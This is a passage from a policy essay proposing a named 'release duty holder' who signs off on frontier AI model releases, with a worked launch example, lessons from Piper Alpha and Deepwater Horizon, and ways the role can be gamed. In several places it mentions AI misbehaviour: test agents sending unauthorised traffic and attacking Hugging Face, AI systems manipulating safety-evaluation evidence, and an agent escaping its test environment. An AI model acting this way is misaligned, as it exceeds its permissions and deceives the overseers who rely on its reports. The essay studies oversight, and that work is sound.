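They answer the first question with a record that has a named owner and that staff write before anyone acts on the decision. It states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. Staff later add what happened. An outside supervisor reads the whole record, while the public gets a summary that names the owner but not the challengers, so that junior staff can object safely. If someone overrode a warning, their name appears too.

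The second measure is a supervisor, an independent team hosted by each company, with the same access as employees and paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The team could stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting AI agents work outside an isolated environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage.

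For the third question, companies would publish how long they took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to check it. The paper warns about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the worrying findings about the last one, but it does not claim that checking should take less time than building. Each company should therefore also publish a rule on what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the test agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

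The paper also has a test for distinguishing real answers from reassuring ones. An answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, although a company that has never stopped anything can pass by saying so.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough to pass. OpenAI's framework identifies a post but not the person who holds it, and the best available figure comes from court testimony that its safety committee twice requested a delay. Anthropic's policy has an effective date, but it does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer or give the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that number more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may reflect either vigilance or poor work earlier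 on.

The paper explains what to record better than it explains how to enforce a refusal. For now, it asks companies only to publish their arrangements. The power to stop a release would come later through a contract, and eventually through law, because the first company to bind itself would bear the disadvantages alone. The appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the vehicle recall, but the paper acknowledges that these are illustrations and do not prove the measures would work for AI.

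### Other proposals for a responsible officer

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require certain developers to name an officer responsible for their safety framework. The requirement would apply to every developer that had started a training run of at least 10^26 calculations and spent $100 million on training in a year. The rules would cover internal use as well as release. If the parties disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would halt until they had resolved the dispute.

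ARI's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines how this might work at a fictional company. The company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Federal testers have 30 days to examine the model without its safeguards, and they find it better at hacking than the company's own tests had suggested. The company's chief safety officer gets seven days to respond, and staff cannot use the model while the company deals with the problem.

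The officer in this story receives the letter and is accountable for the framework, but federal testers find the danger and the company's published rule stops the model. An officer needs less power when a regulator has this much, but without such a regulator, somebody inside the company has to be able to refuse.

An older proposal, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), adapts a model from corporate risk management and gives ultimate responsibility to the senior executives in charge of product development. It advises against splitting responsibility between executives, mainly because splitting it can dilute it. This is a fair warning about any arrangement with two signatures, but the danger is smaller if the two people sign for different things, with the product executive answering for the quality of the safeguards and the duty holder for whether the evidence justifies going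 ahead. If both sign the same statement, each may rely on the other, as the people who signed the Nimrod safety case did.

Committees are another option. Stix and colleagues recommended an oversight board and a separate team to supervise decisions about internal deployment and enforce rules on who may use a model. G42, the Emirati developer, already has a governance board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A committee can bring together more expertise than one person has, so it could advise the duty holder well, but it is harder to hold any one member responsible for a decision.

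Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* reports that British financial regulators once considered a separate senior-manager responsibility for AI, and that the feedback was against it. The later Mills Review also favoured adapting the existing regime, and Curvestone, a vendor writing about the review, says that no firm it engaged wanted a different model of accountability. These views are weak evidence about AI developers, because developers are outside the regime and do not already have an accountable senior manager for each area.

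### What the duty holder signs for, and who appoints them

The release duty holder should sign before staff outside the testing team start using a model, before the model can act outside an isolated environment, before customers get access and before the company publishes the model's weights. Each signature would cover a particular version, set of safeguards, group of users and list of permissions. These limits would be similar to the operating envelope of a military aircraft.

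Training is harder to cover with sign-off, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. Before a large run, the duty holder could at least confirm that security and monitoring were ready. They or a deputy on call should also be able to stop a test already under way, since OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face before there was any release to approve.

Independent directors should appoint the duty holder for a fixed term, perhaps four years, and only those directors should be able to remove the duty holder. The duty holder must know enough to question a test result and should not run research, products or sales. They should receive a salary but no shares. The directors should choose the deputies in the same way, so that managers cannot take a model the duty holder has refused to a deputy who is more likely to approve it.

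A right to refuse may also change who gets the job. Executives might welcome a persistent critic as an adviser but choose someone more agreeable for a role that can stop a launch. A critic who has to persuade people could then be more useful than a duty holder who can block a release but never notices a problem. Having independent directors choose the duty holder reduces the risk of a weak appointment, though directors also want the company to succeed. The company should therefore keep its outspoken advisers as well.

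### Evidence, time and the decision

Whoever wants to release the model should give the duty holder a short safety case, the full test results and a list of unfinished tests. They should also include any written objections and explain what evidence would show that the safety case was wrong. Staff should set the pass marks before they run the tests. The duty holder must be free to question any engineer, order another test and talk to outside evaluators without a manager present.

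Even an insider may struggle to check this evidence. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and a duty holder who reads only summaries is not much better off. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. The duty holder should therefore know which tests AI systems ran and have people repeat some of them using other methods.

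Ten working days from when the file is complete seems a reasonable time to decide on a major release. In ARI's scenario, the company may proceed if federal testers find nothing within their 30 days, because a review without a timetable would be "an indefinite hold". Inside a company, the release should not go ahead if the deadline passes without a decision, because managers would otherwise gain by sending difficult evidence late.

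The duty holder can accept the risk, accept it with limits, or refuse. Limits might mean fewer users, fewer permissions or closer monitoring, and they should expire on a set date so that a temporary arrangement does not become permanent. The duty holder should give written reasons for whichever decision they make, because an acceptance may need explaining later as much as a refusal.

A chief executive who disagrees with a refusal could appeal to a committee of independent directors. To override the refusal, one director would have to answer the duty holder's reasons in writing and sign for the risk in their own name. The duty holder would then no longer be responsible for that risk. The company would send both documents to any regulator that supervises it, and the override would lapse after 30 days unless the director renewed it.

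An override is worth having because the duty holder may be wrong and a refusal can also do harm, for example when a new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one. But the company should not allow an override of a refusal to publish model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

The duty holder should face penalties for signing without reading the evidence or for ignoring a warning, but not for a careful decision that turns out badly. If the directors dismiss the duty holder early, the company should pay them for the rest of their term and explain the dismissal to the regulator. A company could put nearly all of this into a contract and a board resolution without waiting for a new law.

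### An unresolved result three days before launch

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model called L4 on Thursday 18 March 2027. About 400 employees have been using it since 8 February, when the duty holder signed off on internal deployment.

Before general release, Larkfield's framework requires staff to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 disguised requests for help with a serious cyberattack get past the model's safeguards. Testers made 1,000 attempts in February and three succeeded, which met the standard. The duty holder received the complete file on 3 March and has until 17 March to decide.

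On Monday 15 March, an outside evaluator reports a new way of disguising requests. It worked in 6 of 40 attempts, and the model produced usable attacks on software that controls water pumps. Larkfield's engineers suspect that the evaluator had an old version of the filter. On Tuesday they repeat the 40 attempts on the version due for release, and one succeeds.

The product manager finds this reassuring. If the true rate were 1 in 100, testers would still see at least one success in 40 attempts about a third of the time (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%). The duty holder accepts the arithmetic but points out that at a true rate of 3 in 100, they would see at least one success about 70% of the time. Forty attempts are too few to show whether the model meets the limit, and the company has to show that it does.

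The engineers strengthen the filter overnight. Testers can make 60 attempts a day with the new method, and they need 300 attempts without a success to be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1 in 100 (0.99^300 ≈ 5%). That will take five working days, until Tuesday 23 March. By the morning of the launch they will have made only 60 attempts, and even if the success rate were exactly 1 in 100, all 60 would fail about 55% of the time.

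On Wednesday the duty holder refuses general release but accepts a smaller one. From 18 March, 150 business customers whose identities Larkfield has checked may use L4 with code execution turned off, and staff will review every session the filter flags. This permission expires on 1 April. The duty holder also cuts the internal version off from the internet until the tests finish, because employees have been using it with looser safeguards.

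Larkfield expected to earn $3 million a day from the full release and will earn about $500,000 from the limited one, so a week's delay could cost $17.5 million. A competitor also plans to launch on 22 March. The chief executive appeals to the directors' committee. Its chair, who would have to sign the override, asks whether waiting a week would harm anyone. Nobody can think of a way it would, and the chair lets the refusal stand.

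The testers finish on 23 March without a success. The duty holder signs the next day, and general release follows on 25 March.

A single success in the 300 attempts would have required more testing, even though the model might have been within the limit. If the true success rate were 1 in 200, for example, the model would fail this test about 78% of the time. Because the burden of proof is on the company, some sufficiently safe models will be released late.

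Larkfield was also lucky that staff had written a limit in advance and that engineers could fix the fault overnight. A refusal would be much harder to sustain without a clear limit or a quick fix.

### Deciding what the public should tolerate

Larkfield chose its own limit, which measures how often a safeguard fails rather than how likely anyone is to die. There is no agreement on what chance of an AI catastrophe would be tolerable. The main bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act* (text from Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), refers to "acceptable levels" of mitigation. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't set a limit on how likely such an incident may be.

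Risk limits from other industries need care, because a limit on each person's risk can allow an accident that kills many people. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an attack that kills 50 Americans. Averaged over about 340 million people, each person's risk of death is roughly 1 in 680 million a year. That is far below the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, but few people would call the model safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, and this model's risk would be fifty times that limit.

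A government could adopt a similar figure for AI, but developers could not yet prove that a model met it. The duty holder would have to judge whether the evidence made such a low risk believable. This is a serious weakness in the role, but abolishing the role would not fix it. Whoever releases the model makes the same judgement anyway, and others can at least dispute a judgement that is written down.

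NASA's programme rules require consent from the people whose lives are at stake, or from their representative, but an AI company's officer accepts risks on behalf of strangers who have not agreed to them. The officer should therefore be able to refuse a model that the government would allow, but never to approve one that it forbids. Amodei has argued that the government should be able to block models after mandatory outside testing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Until a government takes on this role, the duty holder's signature identifies who took the risk on the public's behalf but does not give that person the right to take it.

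### Penalties and competitors

A fine would be trivial compared with the harm from a catastrophe, and the company might not be able to pay for the damage. An article in Lawfare calls this the "judgment-proof problem" and proposes that frontier developers share liability for whatever one of them cannot pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that a formula based on computing power and AI revenue could estimate how risky each company was. Shared liability would also give companies a reason to watch one another. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect.

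These schemes might compensate some victims and make boards more careful, but they would do little to deter the individual who signs. Personal penalties have to apply to failures that an inspector can find before anyone is hurt. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, after which the signer would lose $10 million. The signer's expected loss is $10,000, less than many executives' bonuses. If the signer would lose $500,000 for never reading the test results, and an inspector has a 1 in 5 chance of discovering that failure, the expected loss from not reading them is $100,000.

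Competitors are a harder problem, and they are why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. That a rival will go ahead anyway is a weak argument against delaying a release by a week, but it could be decisive against a delay of six months.

The duty holder should judge only the company's own model and leave arguments about competitors to whoever considers an override. Otherwise, people could defend any release by arguing that a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. A director who finds that argument convincing can sign the override.

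Only common rules would remove the pressure to keep up. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all recently called in writing for regulation, and in the same five weeks the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only when enough companies have signed up to them. They also expect customers such as hospitals and banks to prefer a developer that can show who checked its model, though they admit this will happen only if buyers ask. That preference seems plausible for customers who have to answer to a regulator.

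### Frequent small updates

Developers can adjust models and filters much more often than they release new models. A duty holder who signed for every change would soon stop reading them, while one who signed only for new models could miss a filter that engineers had gradually loosened. To avoid both problems, staff could log and make any change within the operating envelope, and tighten the safeguards at any time. They would need a new signature to add tools, admit new groups of users or weaken a filter.

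Small improvements in capability can add up. A rule like Anthropic's, which applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, could miss them if staff compared each model only with the previous version. Suppose each of 20 updates raises a model's success rate on hacking tests by 3%. None looks important alone, but together they raise the rate by 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Staff should compare each update with the last version that the duty holder signed for. If the company required a new signature after a total increase of 10%, the fourth update would need one.

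## How the role could be gamed or emptied of content

A company could create the post of release duty holder, give it every power on paper and still make sure that it never delays a launch. This sometimes takes a determined executive, but more often it takes only busy people who want to finish on time.

### Choosing and replacing the person

The easiest way to get a compliant duty holder is to appoint someone who already agrees with the chief executive. But even an independent-minded duty holder nearly always knows what the chief executive wants, and may drift towards it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger told participants that they would have to explain their political opinions to somebody else. Participants moved their opinions closer to that person's when they knew them, and weighed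 the arguments more carefully when they did not.

Outsiders can therefore learn something from finding out who hears the duty holder's explanations and who sets their pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend asking who can dismiss an overseer and who pays the overseer's pension. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, the auditor that signed Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company. The duty holder could also write down a provisional view before meeting any executive, but people tend to defend a position once they have taken it. In the 1989 experiment, participants who had to state an opinion before listing their thoughts spent more effort justifying it.

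If several people may sign, managers can look for the most willing one. Suppose a release is unsafe and each of four deputies independently has an 80% chance of refusing it. A manager who asks them in turn has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4) of finding one who will sign. An outsider should be suspicious if a deputy signed on a day when the duty holder was at work.

Accountants call the same practice opinion shopping. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose any significant disagreements from the previous two years, and the old auditor must write to the regulator saying whether the disclosure is accurate. Each departing duty holder could write a similar letter. The letter might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, so the public might get only a summary.

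A company can also reorganise the post away, as the Ministry of Defence did with the RAF's Chief Engineer. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the older example of the devil's advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church paid for four centuries to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, and John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries together. That increase overstates the effect the objector had had, since the pope wanted more saints and the same reform simplified the procedure. But people who reorganise to save time can easily remove an objector in the process.

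A major release while the post is vacant, or while several managers share its duties, is a warning sign. A company could forbid such releases, but a sudden resignation might then delay an urgent repair unless a properly appointed deputy could take over.

Punishment is harder to see, especially when it falls on staff who bring the duty holder bad news. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico where a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, filled in cards about how their colleagues carried out tasks. One worker told investigators that he had seen people dismissed over a bad card. In a survey shortly before the accident, only 46.3% of participants felt that they could report, without fear of reprisal, a risky situation they had caused. Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, described the survey in the National Academies' *Barriers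 to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018).

That question was about admitting a mistake, so it measures the fear of challenging a manager's plan only indirectly. An outside body could ask an AI company's testers each year about both admitting mistakes and challenging plans, and publish the results. The survey would be cheap, but staff who own shares might hesitate to give answers that could lower the share price.

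### Settling the matter in advance

A company may avoid a review by calling a release something else. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without the usual safety report. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and published the report some weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since it already offered more capable models. But in both cases the company itself chose the label that determined what it published.

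A company could avoid sign-off by calling a release a "preview". Outsiders can check how many people have access to a preview and how long it has been one. Gmail was officially in testing for five years, by which time it had many millions of users. A company could close this loophole by requiring sign-off whenever more than, say, 1,000 outsiders can use a version, whatever it is called. Some harmless trials would then have to wait for a signature, and a trial with 900 users could still do damage if the model was dangerous enough.

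Sometimes the important decision comes so early that the final one hardly matters. Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Steve Rae, a survivor, explains in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that platforms typically shut down for three to six weeks in summer while workers tested the safety valves. That year the operator, Occidental, kept producing during the work because it did not want to lose the income.

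On the day of the explosion, a worker removed the safety valve from one of two pumps and did not have time to put it back. The other pump failed that evening. To keep the platform from losing power, the night shift started the first pump, not knowing that its valve was missing. A better handover would probably have prevented the leak. But if Occidental had stopped production for the valve tests, the operators would not have had to choose between starting a pump and losing power.

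In AI, the early decisions are often promises to customers and investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. No company can pay for commitments on that scale without selling new models, so every later refusal becomes more expensive. Outsiders can compare the dates of the launch announcement and the duty holder's signature. The company could make its launch dates and contracts conditional on sign-off, but some customers would ask for a discount or choose a supplier that offered a firm date.

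Managers can also leave the duty holder too little time. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes how repair crews at a water utility handled a check that took longer than the time they had. One of the researchers spent three months at the utility, partly riding with the crews. The crews had to inspect their vehicles before every shift, and one operator estimated that a thorough inspection could take two people two hours. Crews still completed the checklist but gave less attention to the slow or difficult items.

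The time between receiving a complete file and signing it can indicate whether the signer read it. A careful reader who needs two minutes a page would take 20 hours to read a 600-page file, so someone who signed it after six hours would have relied on summaries. Companies could publish this interval, but Rosenbacke and colleagues expect them to manipulate any timing measure that has consequences, for instance by declaring a review complete while questions remain. They propose that an outside supervisor keep the original timestamps, which would require paying the supervisor and giving it access to internal systems.

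### Assurances that rest on one another

About a year before the Piper Alpha fire, an engineering report warned Occidental's management that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform. Management thought such a fire unlikely and pointed to the existing protective systems, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen.

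Those systems were in poor condition. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual so that they would not suck in divers, and on the night, nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start them. Running the pumps might not have helped much, because tests in May had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected area blocked. A firefighting vessel, the Tharos, was close by. Rae says it was designed to respond within four minutes, but its pumps took 45 minutes to start.

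Several assurances can be worth little more than one if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault in a model. If they test the model independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same laboratory report, and miss the fault only when the report does, the chance is still 1 in 10. TSB's board had this problem when several layers of reassurance rested on suppliers' confidence in their own work.

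Managers on Piper Alpha also took reassurance from paperwork that checked little. Workers were supposed to get a written permit before dangerous maintenance, but the permits were often missing signatures and gas-test results. Managers assumed that all was well because the person who monitored the permits reported no problems, although a senior technician had raised concerns at company headquarters that year. The government inspected the platform regularly, but Cullen called those inspections "superficial", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

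Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government accepted his main one, that each operator should write a safety case, which a regulator would have to accept before a new installation could start work (Hansard, 1990). Operators would also audit themselves regularly. In *Piper Alpha*, Macleod and Richardson (2018) stress his point that auditors must examine what people do as well as what the procedures require.

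False reassurance continued after this reform. In 2013 Haddon-Cave told an oil industry conference marking the 25th anniversary of the disaster that safety cases in some industries had strayed from their purpose and produced "paper safety". His Nimrod inquiry had examined one such safety case. He warned against the false comfort of complexity, compliance with rules, and consensus in meetings, and recommended that people keep being asked to explain, show or prove what they claimed.

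People can fill in a form without it affecting their work, as the water utility's crews did. Nearly all of them thought at least one item on their safety checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross, but they then did the job in much the same way.

An outsider can compare the safety reports for two successive models. Identical paragraphs about a risk that has changed, or a long report without a single failed test, suggest that nobody was trying to find anything out. The duty holder can check more closely by choosing five claims at random before each release and tracing them back to the original test data. This might take two specialists a week. It would miss most errors, since a safety case may contain hundreds of claims, but staff would not know in advance which claims they would have to prove.

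### Stopping powers that people do not use

Piper Alpha shared an oil pipeline with two nearby platforms, Tartan and Claymore, which kept producing after the first explosion on Piper Alpha at about 10 p.m. Macleod and Richardson explain that a valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other platforms flowed backwards into the fire. The burning oil heated the gas pipes beneath it, and the first burst at about 10.20. Tartan began shutting off its oil at about 10.40 and Claymore at about 11.

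Accounts differ on why they waited. Rae says Claymore's manager wanted permission from Occidental's emergency centre on shore, and Human Factors 101 says the crews did not feel empowered to stop without instructions. The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives more weight to what the managers knew. They could tell Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly. They assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the explosion had cut off the people most likely to do so.

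The managers needed clearer authority if permission was the problem or, if they were waiting for a message, a rule for what to do when none came. Cullen found them "ill-prepared" for an emergency on a connected platform and thought joint exercises would have avoided much of the delay, which suggests that a written statement of their authority would not have been enough.

Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the gas pipes in time. To prevent the first pipe from bursting, the managers would have had to act within 20 minutes and without hearing from Piper Alpha. In such an emergency, a power to stop is of little use unless the person who holds it has already decided when to use it.

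After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement made stopping work a formal right in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The Code of Federal Regulations' *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* requires operators to give everyone the authority to stop work, or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. According to the training provider OSHAcademy, only one person on the facility can decide that the danger has passed and let work resume, and that person should record the decision in writing. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists both the authority to stop work and the authority to resume it among the required parts of an operator's safety programme.

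An AI company could usefully copy the idea that anyone may stop a test but only a named person may restart it. Requiring danger to be "imminent" before someone can object would be a mistake. A model might help someone carry out an attack eight months after release, and an engineer who objected the day before launch could hardly call that danger imminent.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended stronger protection for offshore workers, including a way to take unresolved disputes over stopping work to the regulator. Its staff later proposed withdrawing the recommendations, according to an article in the trade magazine ISHN that opposed the move. One point in dispute was whether fear of retaliation had helped cause the blowout. Reformers often struggle to show that fear played a part, because people who were too frightened to speak leave little evidence of what they would have said.

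Researchers who have studied stop-work decisions doubt that a formal right is enough. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found that whether workers stopped work depended on their circumstances as well as their willingness. Havinga and colleagues summarise circumstances such as job security and the reactions workers expected from others. Policies did help, because workers who wanted to stop could point to them.

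At the water utility, operators working alone stopped and handed over all or part of almost half the jobs the researcher observed. They rarely thought of this as a safety decision. They stopped because they needed a different tool or a larger crew, or because their shift was about to end, and they knew that somebody else would finish the job. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be beside a railway and needed a rail observer. Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free.

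The study followed only six repair crews, and a manager who postpones a frontier model gives up much more than a plumber who hands over a leak. Still, the study suggests that an AI company should prepare an alternative in advance, such as a limited release or continued use of the old model. Havinga and colleagues also warn that stop-work policies can create a duty to stop, which makes it easier to blame workers who carried on. A company that told every engineer to halt anything dangerous could later blame the engineer on shift for not doing so.

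The best sign that a stopping power works is when it was last used or rehearsed, and how long the stop took. If a training run costs $2 million a day, an unannounced two-hour drill every three months would cost about $670,000 a year, and engineers would have to make sure that stopping did not damage the run. Training runs should also stop automatically if the company loses contact with its monitoring system, and the company should accept that a broken cable will sometimes halt a safe experiment.

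### Blame without control

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains the "moral crumple zone", a term she coined. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, even if that person had little control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

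A release duty holder could easily end up taking the blame for other people's decisions. After an accident, the company could truthfully say that this person had accepted the risk, even if others had built the safeguards and set the budget.

Prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in December 2015, more than five years after the blowout. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, and a jury acquitted Kaluza. The two men are an imperfect example, since they had real authority on the rig and BP itself pleaded guilty to criminal charges. But Lillian Espinoza-Gala, who served on a group that studied the disaster, blamed financial pressure that began with the design of the well in 2009. Holmstrom added that criminal investigations, which started within days, had made it harder for his agency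 to find the causes.

Before anything goes wrong, outsiders can check whether the duty holder is a crumple zone, someone who would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, by comparing what that person answers for with the money, staff and powers they control. After an accident, outsiders can check whether the company's account of it covers the people who set the deadline. The company could commit in advance to an inquiry that includes those people and keeps its interviews separate from disciplinary proceedings. Keeping them separate would encourage witnesses to speak frankly, but might also make it harder to punish someone who had been careless.

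### Defensive refusal and how to judge it

Fear of blame can also make a duty holder refuse too often. Tetlock and Boettger studied a similar decision in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994). Participants acted as regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. Those who had to justify their decision were more inclined to delay it or pass it to someone else if the drug was not yet on the market. If they kept it off the market, no patient could blame them for a side effect.

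A duty holder has the same incentive to refuse, because the public will see when releasing a model made an attack possible, but not when releasing it would have improved defences enough to prevent one. A refusal is probably meant to protect the duty holder from blame if they do not specify what evidence would change their mind. Companies should require duty holders to specify this, even though managers may then look only for the evidence requested.

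A duty holder should know from the start that colleagues and regulators will examine their reasoning. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave participants the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who were told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, but those told only afterwards did.

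Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought most self-critically when they expected to answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and about how they had reached their decision, and whose views they did not know. Judging people only by results tended to make them defend earlier choices. This supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome.

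In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged by their accuracy, their methods, or both. Forecasters judged by their accuracy did better than those judged by their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those judged by their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. Judging both improved accuracy compared with judging methods alone.

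Nobody can wait for several catastrophes to see whether a duty holder judges catastrophic risk well, but the duty holder could make smaller predictions that can soon be checked. Suppose they give a 10% chance, for each of 20 releases and updates, that outsiders will find a serious way round the safeguards within a month. If outsiders do so for six of the 20, the duty holder was probably overconfident, because six or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the true chance were 10%. Recording the results takes little effort, but somebody else should choose the questions, or the duty holder may pick easy ones.

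### Sending the risk to a higher rank

Many organisations require sign-off from more senior people for larger risks. Getting that sign-off can make everyone think they have dealt with the risk. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance of escaping from its test environment. The engineer refers the risk to a director, who refers it to the chief executive, who signs. The chance is still 1 in 200, because nobody has changed the environment.

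Moving the decision up to more senior people may even make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave found that decisions and budgets at the Ministry of Defence had moved away from the people who knew the work most directly. Two pages of results may be reduced to one amber square on a chart by the time a warning reaches the top.

Seniority helps when it lets someone do what a junior person cannot, such as pay for a better safeguard or cancel the test. A senior person can also see how small risks add up. If 20 managers each accept a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, the company has accepted about a 2% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^20), which none of the managers would notice alone.

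A risk register entry with a new owner but the same safeguards is a sign of an empty referral. Whoever refers a risk upwards should therefore ask for a specific decision, and the senior person should record what they changed or why they changed nothing. This takes time, so a company that referred every minor risk would soon overwhelm its chief executive.

### Why a count of refusals is a poor measure

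A duty holder who has never refused a release may be approving whatever they are given. Or engineers may know what the duty holder would reject and fix the problems before asking for sign-off, which is the best result the role could achieve. A company that wanted to look careful could have the duty holder refuse a few products it had already decided to drop.

A simple count of stops would make the water utility's crews look extraordinarily cautious, though they mostly stopped for practical reasons. Counting can also distort the work. The Deepwater Horizon's owner, Transocean, used the number of observation cards its workers completed each day as a measure of safety. The cards focused on personal injuries rather than the danger of a blowout, and on the day of the disaster people on the rig were celebrating a record low injury rate.

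Many mild interventions can hide the absence of a serious one. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. This is a better measure, but staff could inflate it by leaving an obvious fault in each draft for the duty holder to correct.

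An outside evaluator could test the duty holder more directly by planting faults in some files, such as a missing test or a result from the wrong version of the model. If the evaluator planted four faults a year, a duty holder who read only half the files carefully, and caught faults only in those, would have about a 6% chance (0.5^4) of catching all four. The evaluator would have to reveal each fault before anyone could act on it, and the duty holder would waste some time investigating problems that did not exist. At a company with only a few major releases a year, the evaluator would also have to plant faults in the files for smaller updates to have enough for a meaningful test.
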